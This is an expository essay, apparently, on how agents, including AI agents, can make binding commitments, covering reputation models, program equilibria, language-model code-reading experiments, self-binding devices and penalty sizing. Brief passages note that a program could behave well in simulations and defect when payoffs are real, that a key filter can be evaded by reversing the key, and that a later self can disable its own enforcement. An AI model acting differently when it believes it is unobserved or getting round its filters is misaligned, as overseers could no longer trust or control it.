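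Running more copies is therefore a poor backup against a flaw they share, and an attacker who finds an input that works on one copy can use it on the rest. Copies may still act differently if they receive different inputs or if their choices involve randomness. Topper notes that two agents with the same algorithm may both decide to flip a coin and then act differently because the coins land differently.

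### Reputation

When outsiders can see how an agent treated earlier parties, even a small chance that it is committed can be very valuable. David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed this in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982) with a chain store that faces possible rivals one after another. A rival gains 0.5 if it enters the market and the store shares it, loses 0.5 if it enters and the store starts a price war, and gets 0 if it stays out. Once a rival has entered, an ordinary store does better by sharing than by fighting, but it would rather have no rivals.

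If everyone knows that the store is ordinary, it can't deter anyone. It will share the market with the last rival, because there are no later rivals to deter. The next-to-last rival knows this, so it has nothing to fear either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier rival.

Kreps and Wilson added a small chance, say 0.001, that the store is of a kind that always fights. The last rival stays out only if its credence that the store is of this kind is above 0.5. The next-to-last rival must also consider that an ordinary store might fight to protect its reputation. In equilibrium, when the credence is below 0.5, an ordinary store fights just often enough to leave the last rival with a credence of exactly 0.5 after a fight. The total chance of a fight is then twice the credence, so the next-to-last rival stays out if its credence is above 0.25. With *n* rivals left, the threshold is 0.5^*n*.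 Since 0.5^10 is slightly below 0.001, the first 991 of 1,000 rivals stay out, and an ordinary store doesn't have to fight any of them.

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine generalized this in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (1989). Their long-lived player meets a series of outsiders, who each play once and can see everything it did before. The outsiders think there is some chance, however small, that it is committed to the act it would most like to commit to. If the player is patient enough, it gets nearly the full benefit of a public commitment in every Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone).

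In the proof, the player keeps doing the act it would like to be committed to. Suppose outsiders respond favourably once they give that act a chance of at least one half. Any outsider who gave it a lower chance and then sees it happen must more than double their credence that the player is committed. If that credence starts at 0.001, it can double only nine times without passing 1. At most nine outsiders will therefore respond unfavourably because they doubt the player, and a patient player can tolerate nine bad rounds.

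This works for the chain store because a rival that enters finds out what the store does, whereas a driver who leaves a hitchhiker in the desert never learns whether the hitchhiker would have paid. If all drivers expect ordinary travellers not to pay, and think that only one in 1,000 is committed to paying, none of them stops, so a committed traveller never gets the chance to show that commitment. This is a Nash equilibrium and can last forever. A new agent that needs others' trust before it can show that it's trustworthy may have to offer something else first, such as a deposit.

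In both models, a committed player never slips, so a single lapse proves that the player is ordinary. If outsiders allowed for accidents, they would forgive an occasional lapse, but an ordinary player could then cheat occasionally and blame an accident.

### When others can misread the commitment

An outsider who meets the agent only once and has no record to consult must observe the commitment itself. Kyle Bagwell argued in *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) that even slight errors in observing a commitment can destroy its value. In his model, a leader chooses an act and a follower responds after seeing a noisy signal of it. If any signal can follow any act, however rarely, the pure-strategy equilibria, in which neither player randomizes, have the same outcomes as when the follower sees nothing.

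Suppose the hitchhiker can secretly install a device that makes it pay, and the driver reads its face with 99% accuracy.

1. If the driver is sure that the traveller has installed the device, he puts a dishonest look down to the 1% error and gives it a ride anyway.
2. The traveller then gets a ride with or without the device, so it saves $1,000 by not installing it.
3. The driver therefore can't be right to be sure that the device is there. The only equilibrium without randomizing is that the traveller installs nothing and the driver leaves it behind.

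These steps still hold at 99.9999% accuracy. The problem does not arise in earlier versions of the story because the driver acts on his reading, whereas Bagwell's follower also has expectations about what the leader would choose and trusts them over the signal.

Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that these games also have equilibria in which the players randomize, and that one of them comes close to the result of perfectly observed commitment when the noise is small. They also gave a theory of how players settle on one of several equilibria, which selects that equilibrium.

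In the hitchhiker's case, if being left behind is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the traveller in this equilibrium installs the device with probability 0.961. The driver always stops for an honest face and stops for a dishonest one 99.9% of the time. When he sees a dishonest face, his credence that he will be paid is exactly 0.2, so he is indifferent between stopping and driving on. The traveller is indifferent about installing the device, because going without it saves $1,000 but makes dying in the desert slightly more likely. If the driver's accuracy rises to 99.9%, the traveller installs the device with probability 0.996.

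Bagwell's result depends on the driver being certain, before he looks at the traveller's face, what the traveller has done. In practice, some travellers won't be able to install a device. If more than about 4% can't, then even if everyone else has installed one, a dishonest face lowers the driver's credence that the traveller has the device below 0.2, and he drives on. Travellers who can install the device then have a strong reason to do so, and nobody needs to randomize. Slight noise seems a serious threat to commitment only where outsiders are almost sure, before they look, what the agent has done.

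### Commitment by readable source code

Software can reduce the noise, because others can read the program instead of a face. Game theorists study this with the prisoner's dilemma. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a version in which two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

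Now suppose each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Moshe Tennenholtz studied this game in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), although R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had found the main idea in the 1980s. If both players submit a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against any other program, both get 3. A player who submits anything else meets defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium.

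The two programs commit their authors because the rules of the game require each program to run as submitted. The hitchhiker would need a similar guarantee that the code the driver reads in the desert is the code that will run in town.

Tennenholtz also proved that program equilibria can produce a wide range of outcomes. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) describe these as the outcomes that players can reach with independent strategies and that give each player at least what it could secure if the others set out to punish it. Some of these outcomes are quite unfair. For example, one player could always cooperate while the other cooperates only 60% of the time, giving them payoffs of 1.8 and 3.4 respectively. The first player accepts this because the second player's program will defect against any other program, which would leave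 the first player with 1. This threat is credible because the first player can read the second player's code.

Checking for exact copies is also very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of two programs that differ only by a comment. They do exactly the same thing, but each fails to recognize the other as a copy, so both defect.

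### Cooperation by proof

Mihály Barasz and colleagues proposed a sturdier program in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). It searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Two such programs cooperate because of Löb's theorem, even though each has to work out what the other will prove, which seems circular. The same theorem led the agent in the five-and-ten problem to take the $5.

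1. Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate.
2. If there is a proof of S, both programs find proofs that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate and S is true.
3. The programs can go through this reasoning themselves, so they can prove that if there is a proof of S, then S is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, they can prove S, and they cooperate.

Differences in spacing or wording no longer matter, because the programs analyze what the code does. As long as the proof system is sound, such a program never cooperates with one that defects. But if the programs instead searched for a proof of defection, and defected when they found one, then by the same reasoning they would both defect.

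No computer can search through all possible proofs, but Andrew Critch showed that two such programs still cooperate if they search only proofs up to some sufficiently large fixed length. It's harder to see how the method could work for modern AI systems. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

### Cooperation by simulation

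A program could run the other program and copy the result instead of proving what the other will do. This works if only one program simulates the other, as when the driver in the hitchhiker case simulates a traveller whose program never needs to simulate the driver. If both programs do it, each simulation starts another and neither program ever finishes.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the other player's program, with its own code as the input, and does whatever that program does. Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.05.

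1. The first program cooperates at once with probability 0.05. Otherwise, it simulates the second, which cooperates at once with probability 0.05 or else simulates the first, and so on.
2. The chance that the chain is still going after *k* programs is 0.95^*k*. After 100 programs, this is about 0.006, and it keeps falling towards zero, so the chain ends with probability 1. On average it takes 1/ε = 20 programs, counting the one that started it.
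3. The chain can end only when a program cooperates unconditionally. The program before it copies this, the one before that copies the copy, and the cooperation is passed back to the start.

So both players cooperate and get 3, although each program looks at the other only 95% of the time.

To see whether a player would gain by submitting something else, note that in this game cooperating always costs a player 1, and the other player's cooperation is always worth 3 to it. Suppose a player submits a program that cooperates with probability *q*. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*, and the player's expected payoff is

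1 − *q* + 3(ε + (1 − ε)*q*) = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*q*

With ε = 0.05, the payoff is 1.15 for a program that always defects and 3 for one that always cooperates. The payoff rises with *q* as long as ε is below 2/3, so the player should cooperate. The calculation is the same as for the threat against the attacker. The player gains 1 by defecting but loses 3 if the other program retaliates, so the probability of retaliation, which is 1 − ε, must be at least 1/3 to deter defection.

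The calculation also assumes that the other program behaves in a simulation as it would in the real game. In the theory this holds because the program gets the same input both times and so can't distinguish the two. A program that could distinguish them could cooperate in simulations and defect when the payoffs were real.

A smaller ε makes retaliation more reliable but the simulations longer. Filan (2026), in *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a podcast interview, objected that having two programs simulate each other for so long seems wasteful. Oesterheld agreed, but suggested that a clever compiler could recognize the pattern, draw the length of the chain at random and skip the simulations. Another option is a larger ε. At 0.5, the chain averages only two programs, and a defector still gets 2.5 instead of 3.

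Filan also complained that the program cooperates with one that always cooperates, when it could safely defect and get 4. Oesterheld replied that it isn't obvious how bad this is. A strategic opponent might have chosen at random between a program that always cooperates and one that checks how you treat such programs, in which case exploiting the first would be a mistake.

With three players, the method can run forever. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, which is more than one for any ε below 1/2. Cooper and colleagues fix this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. This recovers nearly all of Tennenholtz's outcomes. They also prove that no simulation-based approach can produce all of them without shared randomness.

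Programs that use proof and programs that use simulation can usually cooperate with each other. Oesterheld's 2022 note considers a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other's. This is easy to prove against the simulating program, which either cooperates anyway or copies the other program's move. But requiring too much reliability can prevent cooperation. Another program, PrudentBot, is designed not to cooperate with programs that would cooperate with anyone, so it also requires a proof that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector with probability at least θ. The simulating program does so with probability 1 − ε. If ε is 0.05 and θ is 0.9, the two cooperate. If θ is 0.99, PrudentBot defects, the simulating program copies it 95% of the time, and both players usually get 1.

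### Experiments with language models

For a long time, programs that could read each other's code did badly in practice. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recalls a 2013 tournament in which the programs received each other's source code. Those that tried to analyse it did so badly that the top three finishers were programs that ignored it and played at random.

Language models can often predict from a program's code whether it will cooperate. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when every name in the code was replaced with a meaningless string. Models did worse on strategies that used randomness.

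If o4-mini's errors were equally common in both directions, an equally accurate driver would need about one traveller in thirty to be a payer before he could trust a favourable reading, compared with one in 397 for the driver who is right 99% of the time. But the test doesn't show whether models can recognize a conditional commitment, because a strategy that retaliates against defectors and one that never retaliates both count as cooperative if their partner always cooperates.

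Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs that played each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in the Coin Game, where two players move around a grid collecting coins and can take coins at the other's expense. Each of ten runs had ten stages. At every stage, an agent could read its opponent's previous program and write a new one, which played ten rounds with access to the opponent's current code. The researchers told some agents only to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

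The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and turned to variants of tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. These strategies work without access to the opponent's code, so the cooperation may come more from repetition than from commitment. Each program also bound its author for only ten rounds.

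The researchers used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which the more successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of either non-deceptive or deceptive agents could be stable. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximizers took over the whole population. Giving agents readable code therefore didn't guarantee that the cooperative ones would win.

Glass replaced the programs with short documents in ordinary English. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either splits them equally with the recipient or keeps them all. The dictator's document can make this choice depend on the recipient's document, and a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both and decides what the dictator does. Because Glass assumes that extra units matter less the more a player has, keeping everything gives a dictator only 0.68 more utility than sharing, while receiving half is worth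 3.43. Keeping everything therefore leaves a player worse off if it has more than about a 0.2 probability of losing them a share from someone else.

Glass ran all 81 pairings of nine strategies, including each strategy against itself. "Mirror", which shares with exactly those who would share with it, came first with 59.06 points. A strategy that always shares scored 48.08, and one that always takes came last with 40.43. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, matched the original decisions in 79 and 78 of the 81 cases, so the result depends little on which model does the reading. Changing the set of strategies could change the result, and Glass points out that no strategy can be best against all possible opponents, because someone could always write an opponent that recognizes it and treats it badly.

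When two Mirror players meet, their rule doesn't determine what happens, because it allows both to share or both to take. The model chose sharing. Glass attributes this to the model rather than to the strategy, so cooperation between Mirror players is only as reliable as the reading model's tendency to resolve such cases generously.

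## Binding by removing the later option

In the games between programs that read each other's code, the rules bound each program by making it run as its author had submitted it. Elsewhere, an agent has to bind itself. The most direct way is to take the unwanted option away from its later self, as Ulysses did by having his crew tie him to the mast.

The social theorist Jon Elster gave this idea its standard treatment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). As Verbeek explains it in *Rational Self-Commitment* (2007), an agent commits itself if it acts now in a way that removes at least one of its later options and adds none. In town, the hitchhiker can pay or keep the money. If something it does in the desert leaves it able only to pay, it has bound itself. Binding itself must also be easier than doing the later act unaided.

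Elster also required that the agent bind itself on purpose, so a smoker who leaves her cigarettes at home by mistake doesn't qualify. The agent must aim to make the later act more probable, which is much less than the certainty required in the argument against precommitment. It must also set up some causal process in the outside world. This rules out what Elster called "decisions to decide", in which people merely steel themselves.

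Elster insisted on an outside process because he thought that people always choose what they prefer at the time. If the later self will prefer to go to the bar, it will stay away only if it can't get in. Verbeek objects that this view gives the earlier decision no weight of its own, and that removing options reduces freedom. For software, it's unclear what counts as outside. A file on the agent's own disk is outside its decision procedure, but it can't bind a later self that can edit it, so the barrier has to be outside the later self's control.

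In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) says he now separates the reasons for precommitment from the devices, since the same thing can be either. People bind themselves against anger, but they also bind themselves to be angry to get their way. The first chapter, *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), lists passion, changes of preference and two kinds of time-inconsistency as reasons. The devices are removing options, attaching penalties to them, delaying them, and staying unaware of them.

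Elster also changed his mind about constitutions, which he had been inclined to see as a way for societies to bind themselves. The historian Jens Arup Seip had told him that "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than his old view. He also came to doubt that constitutions can bind at all. An individual can entrust his will to an outside institution, but there is usually nothing outside a society to enforce its commitments. An artificial agent that controls its own hardware, code and backups is in the same position as a society, while one that runs on someone else's servers is more like the individual.

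### Barriers for an artificial agent

It's easier to stop a later self from acting than to make it act. The ropes that keep Ulysses from steering towards the Sirens couldn't make him hand over $1,000. An AI hitchhiker that deleted every routine for spending the money on itself could still fail to pay by doing nothing.

Deleting or blocking a code path suits promises not to do something. An agent that must never reveal a secret key could delete its function for sending messages, but it would also lose the function's harmless uses. A filter that blocks only messages containing the key would keep most of those uses, but the agent could get around it by sending the key backwards. Deletion fails if the agent can rewrite the function or find another route to the same result. Schelling (1980), in *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command*, describes a smoker who grinds up his cigarettes in the waste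 disposal and is out looking for an open shop three hours later. An agent based on a neural network may have no separate piece of code to delete.

Handing execution to another system can make an act happen as well as prevent one. The hitchhiker could tell a payment service to send the driver $1,000 on arrival in town and to ignore any later instructions. *Don't Let Me Do That!* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2012) mentions gambling machines in Australia, Canada and Norway that make players set a spending limit in advance and shut down when they reach it. The agent then depends on the other system, which may be faulty or may obey the later self. Spinoza compared kings to Ulysses because they tell their judges to apply the law even against the king. But a king may be able to dismiss his judges, and an agent that still has the administrator's password can similarly disable the payment service.

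If the other system uses its own judgment, the agent also has to predict that judgment. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron discussed a drinker who gives his car keys to a friend, who then decides whether he can drive home at midnight. The drinker gives up control on purpose, but the friend might misjudge how drunk he is. A simple program avoids that risk by following fixed instructions, but it would also follow mistaken ones, such as sending the $1,000 to a mistyped account number.

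With escrow, the agent transfers $1,000 to a third party, who pays the driver on proof of arrival and otherwise returns the money. The later self can't refuse to pay because it no longer holds the money. (If the agent would instead forfeit a deposit for not paying, it would still have a choice, and the deposit would be a penalty.) The agent must be able to make the transfer from the desert, and it can't use the money in the meantime. Escrow also depends on the evidence that triggers the payment. If the third party relies on a location report from the agent, the later self can withhold the report and get its money back.

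A time lock makes an option unavailable for a fixed period. The "Christmas Clubs" of the Great Depression, which Kurth-Nelson and Redish mention, held people's savings until it was time to shop for presents. A bank, a safe or a long calculation can enforce the delay. For example, an agent can encrypt a password so that recovering it takes many steps that have to run one after another. If each step takes a microsecond, 86.4 billion steps take a day. The later self can get the password early if it has a faster computer or has kept a copy. Otherwise, it can't get the password until the calculation finishes, even in an emergency.

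Time locks work best against temptations that pass. The hitchhiker's temptation to keep the money doesn't pass, so a hitchhiker that locked the money away for a week would keep it when the week ended.

The earlier self can also withhold information from the later self. Seneca praised Julius Caesar for avoiding the risk of anger by burning letters that would have shown him who had sided with his enemy Pompey. An agent could likewise erase an address or have a filter remove certain messages before it reads them. This requires no guard, but the agent may later need the information for something else. It also fails if someone tells the later self, or if the later self notices the gap and looks for what is missing. It doesn't help the hitchhiker much either, since an agent in town with $1,000 doesn't need any secret information to see that it could keep the money.

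### A program that looks up its decisions

In the comments on *Reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem*, a LessWrong essay, participants dispute whether an agent can bind itself simply by storing a decision. One complained that Spohn's argument for taking one box in Newcomb's problem assumes, without showing, that people can precommit. When the time comes, he wrote, an earlier commitment is "nothing more than a suggestion". Another replied that precommitment is trivially possible and gave a short program to prove it.

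1. It receives a description of its situation.
2. It looks in its memory for a decision stored under exactly that description.
3. If it finds one, it returns that decision.
4. Otherwise, it works out what to do with its usual decision theory.

Suppose a program normally uses causal decision theory. In the desert, it stores "pay" under the description "in town, owing the driver $1,000". When it reaches town, it finds the entry and pays without comparing paying with keeping the money. The later self has nothing to decide, even though the program assigns no probability to paying.

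But the program is bound only under certain conditions, the first being that its later self can't edit the memory. While the hitchhiker is in the car, its situation is "on the road", and it has stored no decision for that, so it uses causal decision theory to choose among the available acts. If it can erase the entry for "in town", it will, because the driver has already picked it up and erasing the entry saves $1,000. Storing "leave the memory alone" under "on the road" helps only if the agent does the same for every other situation in which it could edit the memory. It would be simpler to use memory that the agent can write to only once.

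The agent must also recognize the situation when it occurs. The program looks for an exact match, so if the stored description includes the time 3:00 and the agent reaches town at 3:02, the program finds no match and starts to deliberate. A practical version would need to sort situations into broad types, and the commitment would depend on that sorting. A later self that could influence the sorting might avoid the commitment by deciding that a suburb doesn't count as a town.

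Finally, the software must have no way to bypass the lookup. If another part of it can call the usual decision theory directly or ignore the lookup's answer, the stored decision has no effect. The posted code itself bypasses the stored decision in some cases, because it checks whether the stored value counts as true rather than whether a value exists. In Python, 0 and False both count as false. An agent that stored False as its answer to "reveal the key?" would find the entry, treat it as missing and decide again.

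None of these conditions has to hold with certainty. Suppose the probability is 0.99 that the hitchhiker recognizes the town, 0.999 that the memory is intact, and 0.98 that nothing bypasses the lookup. If the three are independent and the hitchhiker always keeps the money when it deliberates, its reliability is 0.99 × 0.999 × 0.98, or about 0.97. This is well above the 0.2 the driver needed to break even.

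The first participant answered that he had been talking about humans, and allowed that an AI might have this ability. His opponent thought humans had it too. He said he had successfully precommitted many times, and compared occasional failures to the mistakes people make in following any decision theory. But the first participant's objection was about how commitments work, and this reply only answers a demand for perfect reliability. When people remember a commitment, they usually weigh the memory along with everything else, whereas in the program a stored decision prevents the weighing from happening.

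Software can be built either way. If a language-model agent keeps its commitments as notes that the model reads before it acts, the commitments are suggestions in the first participant's sense, even if the model nearly always follows them. If separate software checks each situation first and calls the model only when it finds no stored decision, the agent has a lookup program. Whether such an agent is bound therefore depends on what reads the commitment and whether the model can change it.

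As Verbeek describes it, the philosopher of law Scott Shapiro's theory is that a genuine human decision removes the other options, as the lookup program does, so someone who has decided to go home can no longer enter the bar. Verbeek replies that this would cure weakness of will, since anyone who genuinely decided to do the right thing would always do it. But people plainly do break their genuine decisions. A program with a secure memory could not break its decisions, but only because someone had secured the memory.

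### When a learning agent gives up an option

An agent may also learn to remove its own options without anyone programming it to. Kurth-Nelson and Redish review reinforcement learning models of this, in which an agent learns from rewards which situations are worth reaching. After each step, the agent adds the reward it got to the discounted value of its new situation, then moves the value it had assigned to its last situation part of the way toward that sum.

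In the models, an agent chooses between a small reward soon and a larger one later. Before reaching this choice, the agent can precommit by going instead to a place where only the larger reward is available. An agent with a constant discount rate has no reason to precommit because, as Strotz showed, its preferences don't reverse as the rewards get closer. Humans and animals discount more steeply over short delays than over long ones, so their preferences can reverse.

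*Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) describes an agent made of many "micro-agents". Each has its own constant discount rate and its own estimates of value, and together they discount roughly as people do. In a simplified version with two micro-agents, the patient one multiplies a reward's value by 0.9 for every step of delay, the impatient one multiplies it by 0.5, and the whole agent uses the average of their two estimates. The agent can choose a small reward worth 5, which comes at the moment of choice, or a large one worth 10, which comes four steps later.

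| Steps before the choice | Small reward | Large reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.00 | 3.59 |
| 1 | 3.50 | 3.11 |
| 2 | 2.65 | 2.74 |
| 4 | 1.80 | 2.17 |

The patient micro-agent always favours the large reward, and the impatient micro-agent always favours the small one. But at a distance from the choice, the impatient micro-agent's values are so low that they hardly affect the average. Once the whole agent has learned that reaching the choice leads to the small reward, it will avoid the choice if it can do so at least two steps ahead.

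When Kurth-Nelson and Redish tested four models in 2010, only the one with micro-agents precommitted. The other three discounted as humans do only in special cases, such as environments with no choices. However, *Discounting of reward sequences* reports that, in unpublished simulations, one of these three also precommits after a minor adjustment that makes it track the reward remaining in a trial instead of the total.

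The micro-agent model makes three predictions, according to Kurth-Nelson and Redish.

- Agents precommit more when the later reward is much larger and much more delayed than the sooner one.
- The most impulsive agents have the strongest overall preference for precommitment, but only if they can bind themselves well before the choice. The timing matters much less to patient agents.
- Precommitment depends heavily on how the agent values distant rewards. In the example with two micro-agents, if the patient one multiplied by 0.85 instead of 0.9, the agent would have to bind itself six steps ahead. At 0.84, it would never bind itself.

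The experiments behind these models used pigeons. In *Commitment, Choice and Self-Control* (1972), Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green offered them a choice between two seconds of access to grain immediately and four seconds of access after a four-second wait. The pigeons took the small reward. The researchers then added an earlier choice between two keys. After the same delay, the first key led to the original choice and the second led to the large reward alone. The pigeons chose the first key when the delay was short, and then took the small reward, but they chose the second key when the delay was long.

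In George Ainslie's *Impulse Control in Pigeons* (1974), pigeons could peck a key for a small immediate reward or hold off and get a larger one later. Most pecked it on more than 95% of trials. Three of the ten learned to peck another key beforehand that kept the tempting key from becoming available, and they did not peck it when it had no such effect. So an animal can learn to bind itself, though most in this experiment did not.

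People also precommit. *Restricting Temptations* reports two experiments from 2013 in which participants waited for the larger reward more often when they could precommit than when they had to rely on willpower. The more impulsive participants benefited most, as the second prediction suggests. However, the researchers measured impulsiveness by how often people gave in during the willpower task, and those who rarely gave in had little room to improve. In *Conquering the inner couch potato*, Studer, Koch and colleagues (2018) found that people also use precommitment to make themselves work. Their participants often gave up a small effortless reward in advance, and this led them to choose effort and earn the larger reward more often.

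A pigeon probably doesn't reason that its later self will be weak. Kurth-Nelson and Redish note that nobody knows how much precommitment depends on such insight, and in their model an agent can learn to precommit from past rewards alone. They also consider an explanation in which a system that plans ahead keeps a more impulsive system away from temptation. An artificial agent with a slow planner and a fast learned policy might precommit in the same way.

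An agent can learn to precommit only if its environment offers a way to do so and the agent can recognize it. These models also leave out the driver's response, which is the hitchhiker's reason for binding itself. A learning agent with a constant discount rate could still learn to give up the option of keeping the money, but only by being refused rides.

### How hard the barrier must be to remove

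As a boy, Schelling saw a film about Admiral Byrd's Antarctic expedition and decided to toughen himself by going to bed with one blanket too few. He woke up cold and cursed his earlier self for removing the blanket, but was too cold to get out of bed and fetch it. Schelling's smoker had to go out and find a shop, which was more trouble, but he went because he wanted a cigarette so badly. A barrier works if getting past it is more trouble than the later self thinks it is worth.

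Suppose the hitchhiker has locked in its payment but can try to break the lock in town. Each attempt costs $50 and has a one in ten chance of saving it $1,000. An attempt saves $100 on average, which is more than it costs, so the hitchhiker tries. If it gets only one attempt, its reliability is 0.9. If it gets 20 independent attempts, its reliability falls to 0.9^20, or about 0.12, which is too low for the driver. This danger is greater with software, which can often try again at almost no cost. If each attempt cost $150, the hitchhiker wouldn't try, and it would pay even though it could have broken the lock.

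The best barriers are easy to put up and hard to take down. An agent can erase the only copy of a random 256-bit password in an instant, and its later self would need about 2^255 guesses on average to recover it. The most likely cause of failure is that another copy exists. If the earlier self thinks there is a 5% chance that its later self will find one in a forgotten backup, it should put the chance that the barrier holds at about 95%.

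## Binding by making deviation costly

The hitchhiker that had to spend $150 on each attempt to break its lock paid the driver because breaking the lock wasn't worth the money. Regret-based precommitment relies on the same comparison but needs no lock on the act itself, only a loss that the later self can foresee. For example, the hitchhiker might leave a $1,500 deposit with a third party, who will give it to charity unless the driver confirms he was paid. In town, the hitchhiker can still keep the $1,000, but it would lose the $1,500 deposit, so it pays the driver.

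This isn't a true precommitment, because the later self still has a choice. That needn't worry the driver, who can easily predict what the later self will choose. The deposit also works on a causal decision theorist, because losing it is an effect of not paying. GreaterWrong's *Pre-Commitment* describes a common view in game theory that commitment requires only that the penalty for deviating outweigh the benefit.

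### Another meaning of regret

Decision theorists also use "regret" in a different sense. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) describes it as roughly the difference between the payoff an agent got and the payoff it could have got if it had known the true state of the world. The minimax-regret rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose a traveller can insure a $100 bag for $20. If he insures it and it arrives safely, his regret is $20. If he doesn't insure it and it goes missing, his regret is $80. Under this rule, he should buy the insurance, however rarely bags go missing. The hitchhiker with a deposit doesn't face this uncertainty, because it knows exactly what it would lose by keeping the money.

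An agent that follows the minimax-regret rule can have trouble keeping to its own plans. Halpern and Leung describe a student who has two days before an exam and doesn't know whether it will be hard. In a version of their example with simple numbers, each day of play is worth 3 to her. Studying is worth nothing if the exam is easy. If it is hard, studying on both days is worth 13, and studying on only the second day is worth 5.

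| Plan | Value if the exam is easy | Value if it is hard | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Study both days | 0 | 13 | 6 |
| Play, then study | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Play both days | 6 | 6 | 7 |

On the first day, the student decides to play and then study. By the second day, it is too late to study on both days, so she compares only the other two plans. Her largest possible regret is now 3 if she studies and 2 if she plays, so she plays again. If she still compared each plan with the lost chance to study on both days, the figures would remain 5 for studying and 7 for playing, and she would study. Halpern and Leung prove that an agent that keeps lost opportunities in the comparison never reverses its plans in this way, provided it learns nothing new in the meantime. Whether the student keeps to her plan depends on how she compares her options, not on any penalty.

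### How large the penalty must be

Let G be what the later self would gain by deviating, F the penalty, and e the probability that someone enforces it. Deviating is then worth G − eF on average, so the commitment holds if

eF > G

If G is 100 and e is 0.8, F must be more than 125.

A penalty just below this threshold is worse than no penalty. With F at 120, the later self expects to gain 100 − 96 = 4, so it deviates. The earlier self doesn't get the act it wanted and also loses 96 on average. With F at 130, the later self keeps the commitment, so no penalty is imposed.

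The penalty deters the later self only if it can foresee it, because it acts on its own estimate of e. Suppose F is 150 and e is 0.8, but the later self thinks e is 0.6. It expects to lose only 90, so it deviates and usually incurs the penalty.

The earlier self should choose a penalty large enough to deter deviation, with some margin for error, but no larger, because agents also break commitments by accident. An agent that promised to pay in cash, for example, may find the cash machine empty. If such accidents happen 2% of the time and the enforcer penalizes every breach because it can't tell accidental ones from deliberate ones, a penalty of 1,000,000 costs the agent 20,000 on average, even if it never deviates on purpose.

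An enormous penalty is also useless if the later self can disable the enforcement at little loss to itself. Suppose that loss is *d*. The later self then has three options.

- Keeping the commitment gains it nothing.
- Deviating and risking the penalty gains it G − eF.
- Disabling the enforcement and then deviating gains it G − *d*.

The commitment holds only if G is below both eF and *d*. If G is 100 and *d* is 30, the later self gains 70 by disabling the enforcement, however large the penalty.

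The size of the penalty matters again if tampering can trigger it. Suppose half of all attempts to disable the enforcement fail, and the agent then incurs F. An attempt costs 30 + 0.5F on average, so any penalty above 140 is enough. If tampering can't trigger the penalty, the earlier self has to raise *d* by putting the enforcement where the later self can't easily reach it. A regret-based precommitment therefore usually also needs a barrier that keeps the later self from disabling the penalty, rather than one that blocks the act.

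### Deposits, contracts and reputation

A deposit is the simplest penalty because the agent hands over the money before it is tempted. But F can't be more than the agent can afford to deposit. If the chance of enforcement is 0.8, the hitchhiker has to deposit more than $1,250 to outweigh a temptation of $1,000. An agent with that much to spare could have put $1,000 in escrow for the driver instead. Deposits are more useful when no third party can perform the act for the agent, as with a promise to keep a secret. It also matters who receives a forfeited deposit, because a third party who kept the money would gain by declaring that the agent had defaulted.

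With a contract, the agent doesn't need money in advance. F is what a court would make it pay, and e is the chance that the driver sues, wins and collects. If the agent is a program that owns nothing, the driver can collect only from whoever is responsible for it. The contract then penalizes the agent only if the agent cares about that person's money.

Defaulting can damage an agent's reputation and lose it later deals. Suppose the hitchhiker expects to need ten more rides, each worth $200 after paying the fare, and there is a 0.8 chance that other drivers will hear about a default. The expected penalty is 0.8 × $2,000 = $1,600, which is more than the fare it owes, so it pays. With only six rides left, the penalty is $960, and it keeps the money. If the drivers know how many rides are left, they will refuse it from that point on, and the commitment unravels backwards as the chain store's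 threat did.

An agent may also be able to abandon its reputation. If the hitchhiker can open a new account under another name for $30, and drivers trust new accounts, then *d* is 30.

### A preference for keeping commitments

The penalty can also be part of the agent's own goals. An engineer could add a term to the hitchhiker's utility function that subtracts the equivalent of $1,500 whenever the hitchhiker breaks a commitment. Nobody else has to detect the violation, so e is close to 1 as long as the agent knows it has broken the commitment.

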